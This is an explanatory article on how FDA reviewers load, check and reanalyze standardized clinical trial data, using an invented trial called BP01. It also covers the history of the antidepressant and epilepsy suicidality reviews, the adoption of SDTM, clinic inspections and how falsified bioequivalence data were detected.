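Sponsors will not have to use the new versions soon. The SDTM guide was still a draft in early 2026, and FDA made no changes to the Catalog in the first quarter of that year. If FDA treats the guide as an update to an existing standard, the earliest transition date is 15 March 2027. The requirement could then apply only to studies that start after 15 March 2028, and FDA would receive their data later than that.

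A bigger change could come from real-world data, which is collected outside trials in sources such as hospital records and insurance claims. Drug companies increasingly want to use it as evidence. Many hospitals already exchange records in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard from HL7. In April 2025, FDA asked for comments on whether sponsors might use FHIR to submit study data from these sources. The request did not change any requirement.

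By June 2026, FDA and its partners had reviewed and validated a set of mappings between FHIR and SDTM, which they plan to put in a public registry managed by the National Cancer Institute. A sponsor could use them to look up which SDTM variable should hold a blood pressure reading from a hospital record. Missing readings would be harder to handle. BP01's protocol called for a measurement at week 8, so the sponsor knew to enter NOT DONE when patient 103 did not come. In ordinary care there may be no planned visit to compare with the record, and a gap could mean that the patient was well, went to another hospital or died.

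## How FDA reviewers reanalyze a trial

When BP01 passes the automatic checks, FDA knows that the required files are present and correctly labeled, but nobody at the agency has looked at a blood pressure reading yet. Because the trial is part of an NDA, it goes to CDER, where staff from three offices work on the data:

| Step | Who does it | What it produces for BP01 |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Office of Computational Science, mostly with software | Copies of the datasets that reviewers' programs can open |
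| Data fitness assessment | Office of Computational Science | A list of faults, such as a patient with no dosing record |
| Standard safety analyses | Clinical data scientists in the Office of New Drugs | Tables of adverse events, laboratory results and vital signs for the clinical reviewer |
| Reproducing the main result | Statistical reviewers and analysts in the Office of Biostatistics | The difference of -8, or a discrepancy to explain |
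| Sensitivity and subgroup analyses | The same statisticians | The difference under other assumptions and in parts of the trial |

### Loading the data

FDA stores incoming submissions in its Electronic Document Room. A program called Data Central searches it for new study data five times a day, mostly in the early morning (Wiley 2023, *Data Central*). It checks the files, converts them from XPORT into formats that SAS, R and spreadsheet software can open directly, and emails staff that the data have arrived. It also passes the data to the agency's review tools. If BP01 arrived on a Monday afternoon, a reviewer could probably open ADVS on Tuesday morning.

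FDA has published counts of what Data Central acquired between 8 August 2020 and 7 July 2023. BIMO data helps FDA choose which clinics to inspect. EUA stands for emergency use authorization.

| Application | ADaM | SDTM | SEND | BIMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDA | 7,271 | 3,558 | 1,575 | 425 |
| BLA | 2,864 | 1,096 | 283 | 251 |
| ANDA | 4,773 | 3,198 | 139 | 0 |
| IND | 1,467 | 1,032 | 12,703 | 1 (implied by the total) |
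| EUA | 58 | 34 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 16,433 | 8,918 | 14,711 | 683 |

FDA calls the units "applications" in one caption and "studies" in another. They can hardly be applications, because Chen and Crandall found only 693 NDA submissions with study data in the relevant sections in 2020. That rate would give about 2,000 submissions in three years, and fewer applications, since one application can involve several submissions. The figures probably count packages of study data, because Data Central names its folders by application, submission number, study and data standard. BP01 would then count once under SDTM and once under ADaM, and perhaps again if the sponsor sent corrected files.

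That reading still doesn't explain why there are almost twice as many ADaM packages as SDTM packages, when a trial normally has one of each. Analyses that combine several trials may account for some of the gap. The counts are a poor guide to the number of trials, but they give an idea of the workload. SDTM and ADaM packages together arrived at about 24 a day, weekends included, which would be a lot for staff to find and convert by hand.

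### Checking whether the data are fit to use

The Office of Computational Science then checks the data for faults that could spoil an analysis. Its Core DataFitness service produces automated data quality reports for all new applications, and the office's analysts go through the findings with the medical reviewer. FDA's poster about the service shows a sample report on an invented trial with 30 patients. Five are listed in a treatment arm but have no dosing record. Either they never took the drug, in which case the field for their actual arm should be blank, or the sponsor has lost their dosing data. The software cannot determine which, so the reviewer may have to send the sponsor an information request.

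Other findings in the sample include adverse events with no severity, which some analyses will silently leave out, and 22 derived variables whose define file entries give no method of calculation.

The service also helps reviewers check how sponsors coded adverse events. It compares the doctor's words with the MedDRA terms and gives each pair a score from 0 to 100, based only on spelling, where 100 means an exact match. In the sample report, "Subcostal Pain" coded as "Abdominal pain upper" scores 0, although FDA notes that many low-scoring terms are coded correctly. In BP01, "giddy" coded as "Dizziness" would probably get a low score too. Reviewers can save time by skipping the exact matches and reading the rest.

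A data check may leave only a short written record. For one trial in the application to CBER for BioNTech and Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, FDA (2021) listed the versions of the standards and dictionaries and wrote "Seems fine" beside the annotated form, the define file and the reviewer's guide. The agency also noted that the data stopped at 13 August 2020 and covered only some groups of participants. A reviewer counting adverse events in those files would need to know that later events were missing.

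### JumpStart

JumpStart is a more thorough service in which data experts in the Office of Computational Science run the first analyses of the study data in an NDA or BLA and flag matters for the review team to follow up. According to Pink Sheet's *CDER’s Automated NDA Assessment Tool May Expand Beyond Clinical Reviews*, a 2014 trade press report, clinical reviewers received a data fitness assessment and exploratory safety analyses within two weeks of submission. For BP01, the assessment might report the stray zero in patient 103's identifier, and the safety analyses might show more dizziness on the drug than on placebo.

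The two-week figure is 12 years old, and FDA has since reorganized the work. Core DataFitness now covers every new application, while FDA describes JumpStart and a related service, KickStart, as in-depth support for a limited number. FDA's *Privacy Impact Assessment (PIA)* (2024) for Data Central lists Core DataFitness and "OCS Clinical Services" among the recipients of its data. It doesn't name JumpStart, which is probably part of OCS Clinical Services. The office now has one division for tools and technology and another for regulatory review and research, according to FDA's *Office of Computational Science*. Clinical data scientists in the Office of New Drugs have also taken on standard safety analyses, which are part of what JumpStart was set up to do.

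### Standard safety analyses

At a 2022 workshop, an official from the Office of New Drugs said that FDA had no standard process for reviewing safety in NDAs and BLAs and that practice varied widely between divisions (slides in Duke-Margolis, *DM-FDA Public Workshop on Advancing Pre-market Safety Analytics*, 2022). FDA responded with a standard package of safety tables and figures, which had grown to 60 tables and 22 figures by the time of Beasley's talk, *Standard Safety Tables & Figures for New Drug and Biologic Applications*. Staff always generate the core ones, which cover adverse events, laboratory results, vital signs and differences between subgroups. Others, including detailed sets on muscle and kidney injury, allow a closer look or are available on request.

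FDA's *Good Review Practices* (2025) sets out who does what. A clinical data scientist first agrees on the approach with the clinical and statistical reviewers, then generates the package. The clinical reviewer interprets the tables and can ask for further analyses. The statistical reviewer advises on uncertainty and missing data, and may run custom analyses of a suspected problem. FDA wants the package to make displays of safety data more consistent, and leaves interpretation to reviewers. Sponsors do not have to use the same format for their own tables.

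Some choices are already built into the package. Laboratory results appear in conventional American units by default, so BP01's glucose would be 99 mg/dL rather than 5.5 mmol/L. The limits for abnormal results apply only to adults, though FDA is working on versions for children. The adverse event tables leave out the investigator's opinion on whether the drug caused an event, so a reviewer must judge that mainly by comparing the trial's arms.

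FDA has also created standard groups of related adverse event terms, which FDA's *Biomedical Informatics and Regulatory Review Science (BIRRS)* calls Custom Medical Queries. In BP01, one group could cover both "Dizziness" and "Dizziness postural".

### Tools that work without new code

A clinical reviewer can also explore the data without writing a program. Analysis Studio, a set of eight tools from the Office of Computational Science, produces tables and charts that reviewers previously made with slower software or custom code, according to Thakkar, Li and colleagues, in *OCS Analysis Studio*. In the 2024 version, the reviewer selects an application and a study, and the tool retrieves the datasets from Data Central. The standards make each part of this possible:

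| Tool | What it does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Data Central | Finds, checks and converts new data | Fixed folders and the XPORT format |
| Core DataFitness | Lists faults in the tabulated data | SDTM variable names and the define file |
| Safety Explorer | Makes four standard adverse event tables | Treatment arms, population flags and MedDRA terms |
| Shift Table | Compares patients' laboratory results at baseline and later | Test codes and baseline flags |
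| Hepatic Explorer | Plots signs of liver injury | Test codes, results and the upper limits of normal |
| Custom MedDRA Query Builder | Groups related adverse events | MedDRA terms |

FDA shows a sample table of serious adverse events from Safety Explorer, with a footnote giving the selection rules. The tool selected patients by TRT01A, the treatment they actually took, and SAFFL, the flag for the safety population. BP01 has variables with the same names and meanings, so the tool could make the same table for it without new code. If every sponsor chose its own names, someone would have to identify the treatment and safety population variables in every trial before the software could use them.

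Hepatic Explorer looks for a pattern that suggests serious liver injury, in which a liver enzyme reaches at least three times the upper limit of normal and bilirubin reaches at least twice its limit within the next 30 days. If a result is missing its upper limit, the tool estimates one from the other results for that test. In that case, a reviewer who uses the chart relies on a limit imputed by FDA's software, much as the primary result of BP01 depends on an imputation by the sponsor.

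More than 500 people used Analysis Studio between July 2023 and the 2024 poster, in just over 2,000 sessions. That averages about four sessions each, so many reviewers probably used it only occasionally. Data Central also supplies JMP Clinical, a commercial package that FDA was already testing in 2011, according to its maker, JMP. The agency has also begun to add AI tools. FDA's *Office of Translational Sciences 2025 Annual Report* (2025) counts more than 100 submissions in which staff used AI-assisted tools, with qualified people reviewing the output.

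### Reproducing the main result

The statisticians are mainly responsible for judging whether the drug works. The Office of Biostatistics has nine divisions for different kinds of product or study, and BP01 would go to Division of Biometrics II, which covers heart and kidney drugs. Their work includes checking data quality, validating the sponsor's analyses and examining whether the findings are robust, according to FDA's *Office of Biostatistics*.

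A tenth division supplies statistical analysts, who do much of the programming. Their tasks include replicating the sponsor's results, running further analyses and drafting information requests, according to *Experiences of CDER Statistical Analysts with NDA/BLA reviews* (Sun, 2023), a talk by one of the analysts. They usually read the two reviewer's guides before working with the data.

For BP01, the analyst reruns the short calculation on the week 8 rows of ADVS, gets the same result as the sponsor (-8), and then reads the program that built the dataset.

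Sponsors' documentation and code often make replication difficult. Sun lists define files that do not explain how the sponsor calculated a variable, and others that do not explain their numeric codes. Some sponsors put every analysis in a single program. Others build one table through several layers of macros (reusable blocks of SAS code) without submitting all of them. In a sample information request, FDA asks a sponsor to explain step by step how it calculated the average weekly dose and the number of adverse events at each dose level. It also asks for simplified, macro-free code that reads only the submitted datasets.

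Reviewers have also had trouble with programs written in R. They have sometimes been unable to install the packages a program needed or to run it outside the sponsor's computer system. A program may, for instance, look for its data on a network drive that exists only at the company. Checking a submission against the technical rejection criteria does not catch such problems, because it does not involve running the code. FDA does not endorse either R or SAS, but it has recently asked some sponsors to supply equivalent SAS code for analyses they submitted in R, according to R Consortium's *Making R Submissions Reviewable for FDA* (2026).

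### Changing the assumption about one patient

After reproducing the -8, the statistician would want to know how much of it depends on patient 103's imputed reading. The R code below repeats the sponsor's comparison, then changes how it handles her data. PARAMCD is the short code for the measurement.

```r
wk8 <- subset(advs, PARAMCD == "SYSBP" & AVISIT == "Week 8" & ITTFL == "Y")

# The sponsor's result
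t.test(CHG ~ TRT01P, data = wk8, var.equal = TRUE)

# Leave out the imputed row
t.test(CHG ~ TRT01P, data = subset(wk8, DTYPE == ""), var.equal = TRUE)

# Assume no change from baseline for patient 103
wk8$CHG[wk8$DTYPE == "LOCF"] <- 0
t.test(CHG ~ TRT01P, data = wk8, var.equal = TRUE)
```

The results below include a 95 percent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data:

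| Treatment of patient 103 | Her change | Average on the drug | Difference from placebo | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry week 4 forward | -16 | -11 | -8 | -13.7 to -2.3 |
| Leave her out | None | -9.3 | -6.3 | -11.4 to -1.3 |
| Assume no change | 0 | -7 | -4 | -11.0 to 3.0 |

The drug looks better than placebo in all three rows, but the interval in the last row includes zero, so the data are also consistent with the drug having no effect. Changing one assumption about one patient can make a successful trial inconclusive.

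The statistician can also run a tipping-point analysis, which finds how high patient 103's week 8 pressure would have to be to change the conclusion. At 145, the whole interval would still be below zero, but at 146 it would include zero. Her pressure was 150 before treatment and 134 at week 4, so the trial succeeds only if at least 5 points of that 16-point drop remained at week 8.

The reanalysis takes minutes because the sponsor has already done the slow work of preparing the data. The DTYPE variable marks each imputed row, which also contains the patient's treatment arm, baseline value and change from baseline.

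Choosing between the three results takes longer, and the standards help little. The statistician would check the disposition data to see why patient 103 left the trial. If she moved to another city and kept taking the pill, 134 may be a fair guess at her missing reading. If she stopped taking it because it made her dizzy, her pressure probably went back toward 150, and carrying the lower reading forward would credit the drug with a benefit she no longer had. Leaving her out avoids guessing her reading, but the result then describes only patients who stayed in the trial. If the record shows only that she withdrew, the statistician and the clinical reviewer have to decide together how much weight to give the -4.

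In real trials, many patients have missing readings. Statisticians often handle these with multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values and combines the results. Sun asks sponsors to specify any such method in the reviewer's guide, because a reviewer cannot repeat the calculation without knowing how the sponsor generated the values.

### Subgroups

Reviewers also check whether the result holds across different groups of patients. FDA's *Biostatistics New Drug Application Review Template* (2005) told statisticians to report results by sex, race and age, and to add other groups, such as geographic regions, where relevant. ADaM makes this easy because the analysis data already include columns for these groups.

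BP01's two clinics show why reviewers have to be careful with the results:

| Clinic | Difference with week 4 carried forward | Difference assuming no change for patient 103 |
|---|---|---|
| First | -9 | -1 |
| Second | -7 | -7 |

With the sponsor's method, the drug appears to work slightly better at the first clinic. If patient 103's pressure went back to its starting level, the drug appears to do almost nothing there. Each clinic has only two patients on the drug, so neither pattern means much, but a reviewer who saw only the first column might not realize how much the result depends on what is assumed about patient 103.

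### What reaches the public

Under the 2005 template, the FDA statistician describes the sponsor's methods and results as well as the FDA's, and explains any difference in the conclusions. For BP01, the statistician would report all three figures (-8, -6.3 and -4) and identify the missing reading as the cause of the difference. The statistician would not recommend approval or rejection, because the template puts that outside the scope of a statistical review. Other staff weigh the statistical findings alongside the safety results and the need for the drug.

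FDA does not appear to publish figures on how often its reviewers get a different number from the sponsor, or how often the difference changes a decision. Its annual report lists more than 10,000 regulatory reviews by the Office of Translational Sciences in 2025, but these cover four types of application and don't necessarily involve recomputing a trial result. Even FDA would find it hard to count the decisions that changed because of a different number. If it rejected BP01, for example, the reason would probably be some combination of the missing reading, the dizziness and the small number of patients.

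Reviewers' findings can also be hard for doctors to find, because the journal article on a trial usually comes from its investigators and sponsor. Craven (2025) reports in *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences want FDA and other regulators to publish their own analyses on academic platforms alongside those articles. A doctor who read that BP01's drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points could then see there that the figure might be 4.

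## Why reanalysis became routine

FDA's statisticians were reanalyzing trials before sponsors had to submit data in SDTM. Their 2005 review template already had them report their own results beside the sponsor's, more than a decade before the mandate took effect. Standardized data therefore did not make reanalysis possible, but they may have made it easier, faster and more repeatable. Two large safety reviews from before the mandate are a good test of both claims, because FDA had to collect the data for each by special request.

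### Patient data before SDTM

FDA controls drug approval, so it can require patient-level data as a condition. Since the 1980s its regulations have required case report tabulations, which list the data on each patient in the main trials. When submitted on paper, these could fill many volumes. A reviewer could easily look up one patient, but to recompute an average, someone had to type the numbers into a computer or ask the sponsor for a file.

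US law also forbids the FDA to disclose trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which gives sponsors some assurance that competitors won't see the data they submit. It is hard to tell how much this assurance matters, since a company that wants approval has to submit the data anyway.

In January 1999, FDA published guidance that let sponsors submit electronic datasets, in the XPORT format they still use, instead of paper tabulations. The guidance left most of the layout to the sponsor. As late as fiscal 2003, only 7 percent of new drug applications and efficacy supplements (requests to add a new use to an approved drug) were fully electronic, according to FDA's *Assessment of the Impact of Electronic Submissions and Data Standards*, which the consulting firm Booz Allen wrote for the agency around 2017. By fiscal 2016, 99 percent were fully electronic. Many of the earlier applications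 combined paper and electronic files, and some were almost all paper with a single electronic dataset. When an application came on paper, some reviewers informally asked the sponsor for the data files.

CDER began accepting SDTM in July 2004, within weeks of its first release. By then, FDA was in the middle of a reanalysis that it could not delay for the new format.

### Antidepressants and suicide

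In 1990 the psychiatrist Martin Teicher and colleagues described six adults who had become suicidal while taking Prozac. The drug's maker, Lilly, pooled its own trials and found no increase in risk, and in 1991 most of FDA's outside advisers saw no clear evidence of one. The question arose again in the early 2000s, this time about children. In *Overview for December 13 Meeting of Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee* (2006), Laughren, who ran FDA's psychiatry products division, recounts what the agency did next.

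FDA pooled 24 short placebo-controlled trials with more than 4,400 young patients. The main difficulty was that each company had coded suicidal events somewhat differently, so adding up their counts would have combined different kinds of events. FDA therefore asked for electronic datasets and case narratives, which are written accounts of what happened to each patient. The National Academies' *CNS Clinical Trials* (2010) describes how Kelly Posner of Columbia University helped develop a common classification, with separate categories for completed suicide, attempts, preparation for an attempt, and suicidal thoughts. Using these categories, FDA found an average risk of suicidal thoughts or behavior of 4 percent on the drugs and 2 percent on placebo. None of the patients had killed themselves. Early in 2005, FDA put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on the drugs' labels.

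FDA then extended the work to adults. It asked manufacturers to review all their placebo-controlled adult trials using a similar method and expected this to take at least a year, according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA Requests Adult Antidepressant Suicidality Data*. It took about two years, from the advisers' meeting on children in September 2004 to the results in November 2006. The final dataset covered 372 trials and almost 100,000 patients. FDA's safety reviewers and statisticians analyzed it separately, using somewhat different methods, and got substantially the same results.

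The analysis suggested that the risk was greatest in younger patients, declined with age and might reverse in the elderly. Outside researchers had looked at many of the same trials but could not have shown this. One group worked from published reports, which had no information on adverse events for 58 percent of the eligible patients. Another had company data from the British regulator but no patient-level records, so it could not divide the results by age. Unlike both groups, FDA had access to the patient-level records, and it had this access without a common data standard.

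### Epilepsy drugs

The second review, of drugs for epilepsy, copied the method of the first. Its timetable can be pieced together from Levenson (2008), in *Antiepileptic Drugs and Suicidality*, FDA's statistical review, and from a public alert:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2005 | FDA sends its first letters to sponsors |
| July 2005, May 2006 and January 2007 | FDA writes again for information it still needs |
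| 7 November 2007 | An FDA medical officer delivers the merged dataset to the statisticians |
| 31 January 2008 | FDA announces the result |
| 23 May 2008 | FDA issues a corrected statistical review, after fixing two small discrepancies in the data |

The FDA told the sponsors exactly how to find and code the events. They had to include every death and serious adverse event during treatment or within a day of stopping it, then search the text of their adverse event data for specified words. For each possible case, they wrote a narrative that did not reveal the treatment and used it to assign a code, such as 1 for a completed suicide, 2 for an attempt or 4 for suicidal thoughts. Patients with no event got a 0. Because the sponsors did the coding, some of the judgments were made by companies with an interest in the result.

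FDA also specified the layout of the datasets. One had a row for each event, with the patient's age, sex, treatment and other details, and another described the trials. In effect, the agency wrote a small data standard for a single question. The medical officer, Evelyn Mentari, still had to check the files against the instructions, combine them, remove trials that did not qualify and sort the conditions treated into 21 categories.

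The standard left at least one important term undefined. Sponsors had to state whether each trial site was in North America, but FDA did not specify which countries that included, so one company could have counted Mexico and another left it out. Readers cannot tell from the review whether all the sponsors used the same definition. This matters because location was one of the two factors that seemed to affect the result most. The odds of suicidal thoughts or behavior were 4.5 times as high on the drugs as on placebo outside North America and 1.4 times as high within it.

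The main analysis covered 199 trials of 11 drugs, with 27,863 patients on a drug and 16,029 on placebo. Suicidal thoughts or behavior occurred in 0.37 percent of patients on a drug and 0.24 percent of those on placebo. After allowing for differences between trials, Levenson estimated that the odds were 1.8 times as high on the drugs, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.24 to 2.66. The trials averaged about 220 patients and fewer than one case each, so no reviewer could have found this risk by studying them one at a time. FDA announced in *Suicidal Behavior and Ideation and Antiepileptic Drugs* (2008) that it was requiring a warning on the whole class of drugs, under powers Congress had granted in 2007.

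### What a common layout would have changed

The adult antidepressant review and the epilepsy review together covered more than 140,000 patients, and FDA completed both when SDTM was voluntary and rarely used. FDA could therefore reanalyze trials before standardized data became common.

The narrower claim is better supported, but only in part. FDA took 32 months to get from its first letter on epilepsy drugs to a merged dataset. If the trials had been in SDTM and FDA had already held the data, its staff could have found each patient's age, treatment and adverse events without waiting for sponsors to prepare special files. Classifying the events would still have been slow, because a common layout doesn't help someone read an account of an overdose and decide whether the patient had meant to die. Levenson doesn't say how long each part took, so we can't tell how many of the 32 months SDTM would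 have saved.

The stronger argument for a standard is that FDA could reuse the data. The epilepsy dataset recorded only suicidal events. If FDA had next wanted to know whether the same drugs caused falls, it would have had to ask the sponsors for new files and wait again. An SDTM submission contains all the adverse events that the sponsor recorded.

### Why few sponsors volunteered

Sponsors could use SDTM from 2004, but for years most did not:

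| Fiscal year | Applications counted | Share with SDTM data |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NDAs and efficacy supplements | 10% (22 of 220) |
| 2011, first months | NDAs and efficacy supplements | 15% (11 of 73) |
| 2012 to 2016 | NDAs, BLAs and efficacy supplements sent to CDER | 49% (753 of 1,525) |
| 2016 alone | NDAs, BLAs and efficacy supplements sent to CDER | 54% |

The first two rows come from Booz Allen Hamilton's *Assessment of the Impact of the Electronic Submission and Review Environment* (2011), and the others from the firm's later report. The jump between the two reports' figures is probably exaggerated, because CDER at first counted an application only if the sponsor mentioned SDTM in the cover letter or a reviewer noticed it. Staff kept the list in a spreadsheet. In March 2011, CDER began to identify SDTM applications automatically from their define files. Slides by Chhatre, a Booz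 Allen consultant who worked on data standards at FDA, chart a separate group of NDAs that were in SDTM although their sponsors had not said so.

The later figures have a different weakness, because they count an application if even one of its studies used SDTM. Even by this generous count, about half of applications had no SDTM data in the last year before the deadline. Fitzmartin and colleagues give a higher figure for that year, 76 percent, but it is a share of study data, not of applications.

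The 2011 report gives several reasons for the slow start. FDA did not require SDTM, and sponsors hesitated to adopt a standard that kept changing. The implementation guide was ambiguous, so even willing sponsors applied it differently. Most FDA reviewers preferred standardized data, but some complained that SDTM "chopped up" a patient's record across datasets, which made special software necessary. Sponsors had little reason to convert their data for reviewers who lacked the right tools, and those tools were of limited use until most sponsors converted.

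Supporters of the standards argued that sponsors would benefit too. In 2006, CDISC, the industry association PhRMA, and the research firm Gartner estimated that using standards from the start of a study could save up to 8.1 months and about $9 million. Most sponsors evidently did not believe the estimate or did not expect such savings themselves.

The deadline made the standard formats mandatory. Sponsors also had to decide on data standards earlier, because the rule depends on when a trial starts. *FDA Tells Industry* (Gaffney, 2014) reported, when the agency published its draft, that FDA considered the meeting just before an application too late to begin discussing data standards. According to Gaffney, the aim was to make submissions easier and cheaper to review, analyze and archive.

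FDA does not appear to have published a comparable adoption figure for any year after 2016. The closest figure comes from Chen and Crandall, who found that 76 percent of human trials submitted in 2020 passed two of the automatic checks. An older trial could pass without any SDTM data, so this is not an adoption rate.

### A standard that users helped to write

When Congress gave FDA the power to require a format in 2012, the agency could use one that already existed. FDA's medical and statistical reviewers had taken part in CDISC's meetings on ADaM since work on it began in 2004. In 2006, CDISC, FDA and drug companies tested SDTM and ADaM together in a pilot project, and the reviewers concluded that sponsors should build the analysis data from the tabulated data. Sponsors now usually do this, which is why a reviewer can trace patient 103's imputed reading back to a row in VS.

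By 2017, FDA was meeting with CDISC every month. It also belonged to a coalition that wrote guides to the data needed for particular diseases. CDISC had released 25 of these guides and was working on 21 more. Members of the user group PHUSE, from industry and FDA, wrote the templates that sponsors use for both reviewer's guides.

Reviewers knew which questions they would ask, while sponsors knew what clinics could record and what their programmers could produce. The arrangement still missed some problems. For example, CDISC did not supply test datasets with new versions of its standards, so FDA could not fully check beforehand whether its software would work with a new version.

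### Fees, staff and software

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund FDA's reviews, and in return the agency has committed to deadlines. In the years before the data-format mandate, its target for most standard applications was 304 or 365 days, depending on the type of drug. The fees paid for reviewers and, from 1997, for a long effort to modernize FDA's computer systems. Under these deadlines, the time reviewers spent working out a sponsor's variable names left them less time for analysis. FDA's Theresa Mullin called the variability of applications "a major obstacle to timely, consistent, and efficient review", Applied Clinical Trials reported. The 2012 act that renewed the fees also let FDA require a data format, as the Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* explains.

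Reusable software came later. It depended on the common layout and on people who knew how to use the software. In the 2011 survey, 73 of 130 reviewers who used the statistical program JMP either lacked confidence with it or rarely opened it. Around 2017, about a fifth of the staff surveyed were unsure whether they had ever reviewed SDTM or ADaM data.

Of these causes, legal power and skilled staff look indispensable, since FDA could not have done either suicide review without them. Electronic files were nearly indispensable, because nobody could have retyped the records of 100,000 patients in a reasonable time. The common layout and the software reduced the work needed for each further analysis, and the deadline extended that benefit to data from sponsors who would not have adopted the layout voluntarily. The causes overlapped for years and FDA never introduced one of them alone, so nobody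 can say exactly how much each contributed.

### Looking for a measured effect

The best published evidence comes from the later Booz Allen report, which compared original applications to CDER with and without SDTM data between fiscal 2012 and 2016. The last three rows here leave out drugs in a separate review program, mostly those with new active ingredients, and applications with major late amendments:

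| Measure | With SDTM | Without SDTM |
|---|---|---|
| FDA refused to file the application | 2% (7 of 378) | 9% (28 of 304) |
| Approved in the first review cycle, standard review | 61% (77 of 127) | 50% (58 of 117) |
| Average days to finish the main clinical review, priority review | 123 | 140 |
| Average days to finish the main clinical review, standard review | 254 | 237 |

The difference in refusals is too large to be luck, but SDTM may not have caused it. Before the mandate, sponsors chose whether to use the standard, and careful or well-funded companies may have been more likely both to choose it and to submit a complete application. One reviewer told the consultants that it all depended on whether the sponsor "cared enough to do a good job with it". The difference in first-cycle approvals could easily be chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about -1 to 24 percentage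 points. Reviews with SDTM were faster for priority applications and slower for standard ones.

The 2011 report found the opposite pattern for approvals. Among standard applications, FDA had approved 63 percent of those with SDTM data and 76 percent of those without. Only 54 applications had SDTM data, and some reviewers thought they were more complicated than the rest. Most were probably also recent, so they had had less time to win approval after an initial rejection. Because the difference changed direction between the two reports, both comparisons most likely reflect mainly which sponsors chose SDTM.

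Review time may also be the wrong measure of the benefit, because FDA works to its deadlines. For the largest group of standard applications, review took an average of 306 days with SDTM and 295 without, against a target of 304. A reviewer who saves two weeks on preparing data may use them for further analyses, which would make the review better but no faster. Of about 50 primary clinical reviewers who answered a survey, 88 percent agreed that standardized data reduced their preparation time, and 85 percent agreed that it gave them more time to think. These are opinions from a small group, but they are the most direct evidence available on cost and speed.

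The consultants also tried to measure how standardized each application was by testing whether its data could produce 48 routine tables and charts. High-scoring applications drew about as many questions from the FDA as low-scoring ones.

All these figures cover the period before the mandate. FDA has published no measurement of how the mandate affected the speed or quality of reviews. Its June 2026 assessment covers the impact of requiring standards in one paragraph, without figures, and refers readers to an earlier assessment. The agency could still try to compare trials that began just before 17 December 2016, which were exempt, with those that began just after. It would have to count the hours its reviewers spent on each, because the length of a review would mostly reflect its deadline.

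## What standardized data cannot show, and what they cost

Suppose a nurse at BP01's second clinic forgot to measure patient 202's blood pressure at week 8 and entered a plausible guess of 144. The row in VS has the right test code, unit and date, and its identifier matches the one in DM. ADVS correctly gives a change of -12 from the baseline of 156. An FDA analyst who reruns the sponsor's program gets the expected difference of -8 between the arms. If the patient's pressure was still 156, the difference should have been -5.

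Validation rules cannot show whether anyone took a recorded measurement, because they only compare entries in the files with each other and with lists of permitted values. Somebody has to check records outside the submission to find out.

### Inspecting the clinics

At some clinics, FDA inspectors compare the original records with the data FDA received, including primary endpoints, adverse events, protocol deviations and laboratory results, according to University Hospitals' *FDA Inspections Guide* (2025). At BP01's second clinic, an inspector would look for the 144 in patient 202's chart. If the entry were blank, the inspector would discover the guess. If the nurse had also written 144 in the chart, the records would agree, and the inspector would need other evidence, such as an appointment book showing that the patient never came.

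FDA does not have to inspect any clinics before it approves a drug, but it usually does when the active ingredient is new or when a sponsor wants to add a new dose, use or group of patients. Alfaro (2024), in *FDA's Good Clinical Practice Compliance Review for NDAs and BLAs*, counts about 420 inspections of this kind in fiscal 2023, 82 percent at clinical investigators' sites and the rest at sponsors and their contractors. Inspectors visit an average of two or three clinics per protocol, which would cover every clinic in BP01 but leave about 97 unvisited in a trial with 100.

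The submitted data help FDA choose which clinics to inspect. A site selection tool calculates a risk score for each clinic from its enrollment, efficacy results, complaints, serious adverse events, protocol deviations and the time since its last inspection. Staff also consider factors the tool leaves out, such as how much one clinic affects the overall result. Sponsors have often sent the information needed for these choices in inconsistent formats, which slowed planning. FDA's *Standardized Format for Electronic Submission of NDA and BLA Content* (2024) therefore sets a standard format, including a dataset that summarizes each clinic's characteristics and results. The format becomes compulsory in December 2026.

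Alfaro describes an inspection that found a fault in the main outcome of a late-stage trial. A doctor was supposed to rate patients' symptoms on an electronic device before they received a three-hour infusion of the drug. For two patients, the infusions ended at 12:30 and 12:40, but the device showed that the doctor had started entering the ratings at 12:45 and 12:52. The doctor claimed to have examined both patients beforehand and entered each patient's ten scores from memory. There were no paper notes to confirm this. For some patients, the doctor had also logged in as a colleague.

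If the sponsor had submitted the clock times, a program could have found the late entries, but it could not have identified who typed them. The inspectors' office recommended a sensitivity analysis, so the statisticians had to find out how much the result depended on ratings that might be unreliable.

### Falsified blood samples

False data sometimes contain a pattern that a reviewer can find without a site visit. The maker of a generic drug normally has to show that the drug is bioequivalent to the brand-name product, meaning that the body absorbs about the same amount of the drug from each product at about the same rate. Volunteers take both products at different times, and a laboratory measures the drug in their blood. The generic usually passes if the 90 percent confidence interval for the average ratio between the two products lies between 0.8 and 1.25.

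In November 2019, FDA inspected two contract research companies in India, Synchron Research Services and Panexcell Clinical Lab. At each one, the inspectors asked staff to split a study in two and calculate the result for each part. These are the ratios for the peak concentration of the drug, from FDA's letters to Synchron and Panexcell:

| Company | Volunteers | Ratio of generic to brand | 90% confidence interval | Result |
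|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchron | 1 to 41 | 1.36 | 1.16 to 1.59 | Fail |
| Synchron | 42 to 72 | 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.89 | Fail |
| Synchron | All 72 | 1.04 | 0.90 to 1.19 | Pass |
| Panexcell | 1 to 12 | 0.71 | 0.65 to 0.78 | Fail |
| Panexcell | 13 to 24 | 1.42 | 1.24 to 1.62 | Fail |
| Panexcell | All 24 | 1.01 | 0.87 to 1.16 | Pass |

Both studies passed only because the errors in their two parts offset each other. A volunteer's number should be unrelated to how their body absorbs a drug.

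In the Synchron study, FDA also found 16 pairs of volunteers, one from the first group and one from the second, whose drug levels rose and fell almost identically. Most of the measurements in each pair matched closely enough to meet the company's own standard for repeat tests of a single sample. One possible explanation is that someone saw that the generic was testing too strong and reused earlier blood samples under new labels to balance the result. FDA concluded that the data were false but did not give a motive.

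The inspectors then found a notebook that listed 14 of the 16 pairs. Synchron said that an employee had used it to keep track of samples that needed retesting. But 66 volunteers had such samples, and the page listed only 28 volunteers. For 13 of those 28, the employee had never taken the relevant samples out of the freezer. FDA agreed that Synchron's study records were complete but doubted that they were valid.

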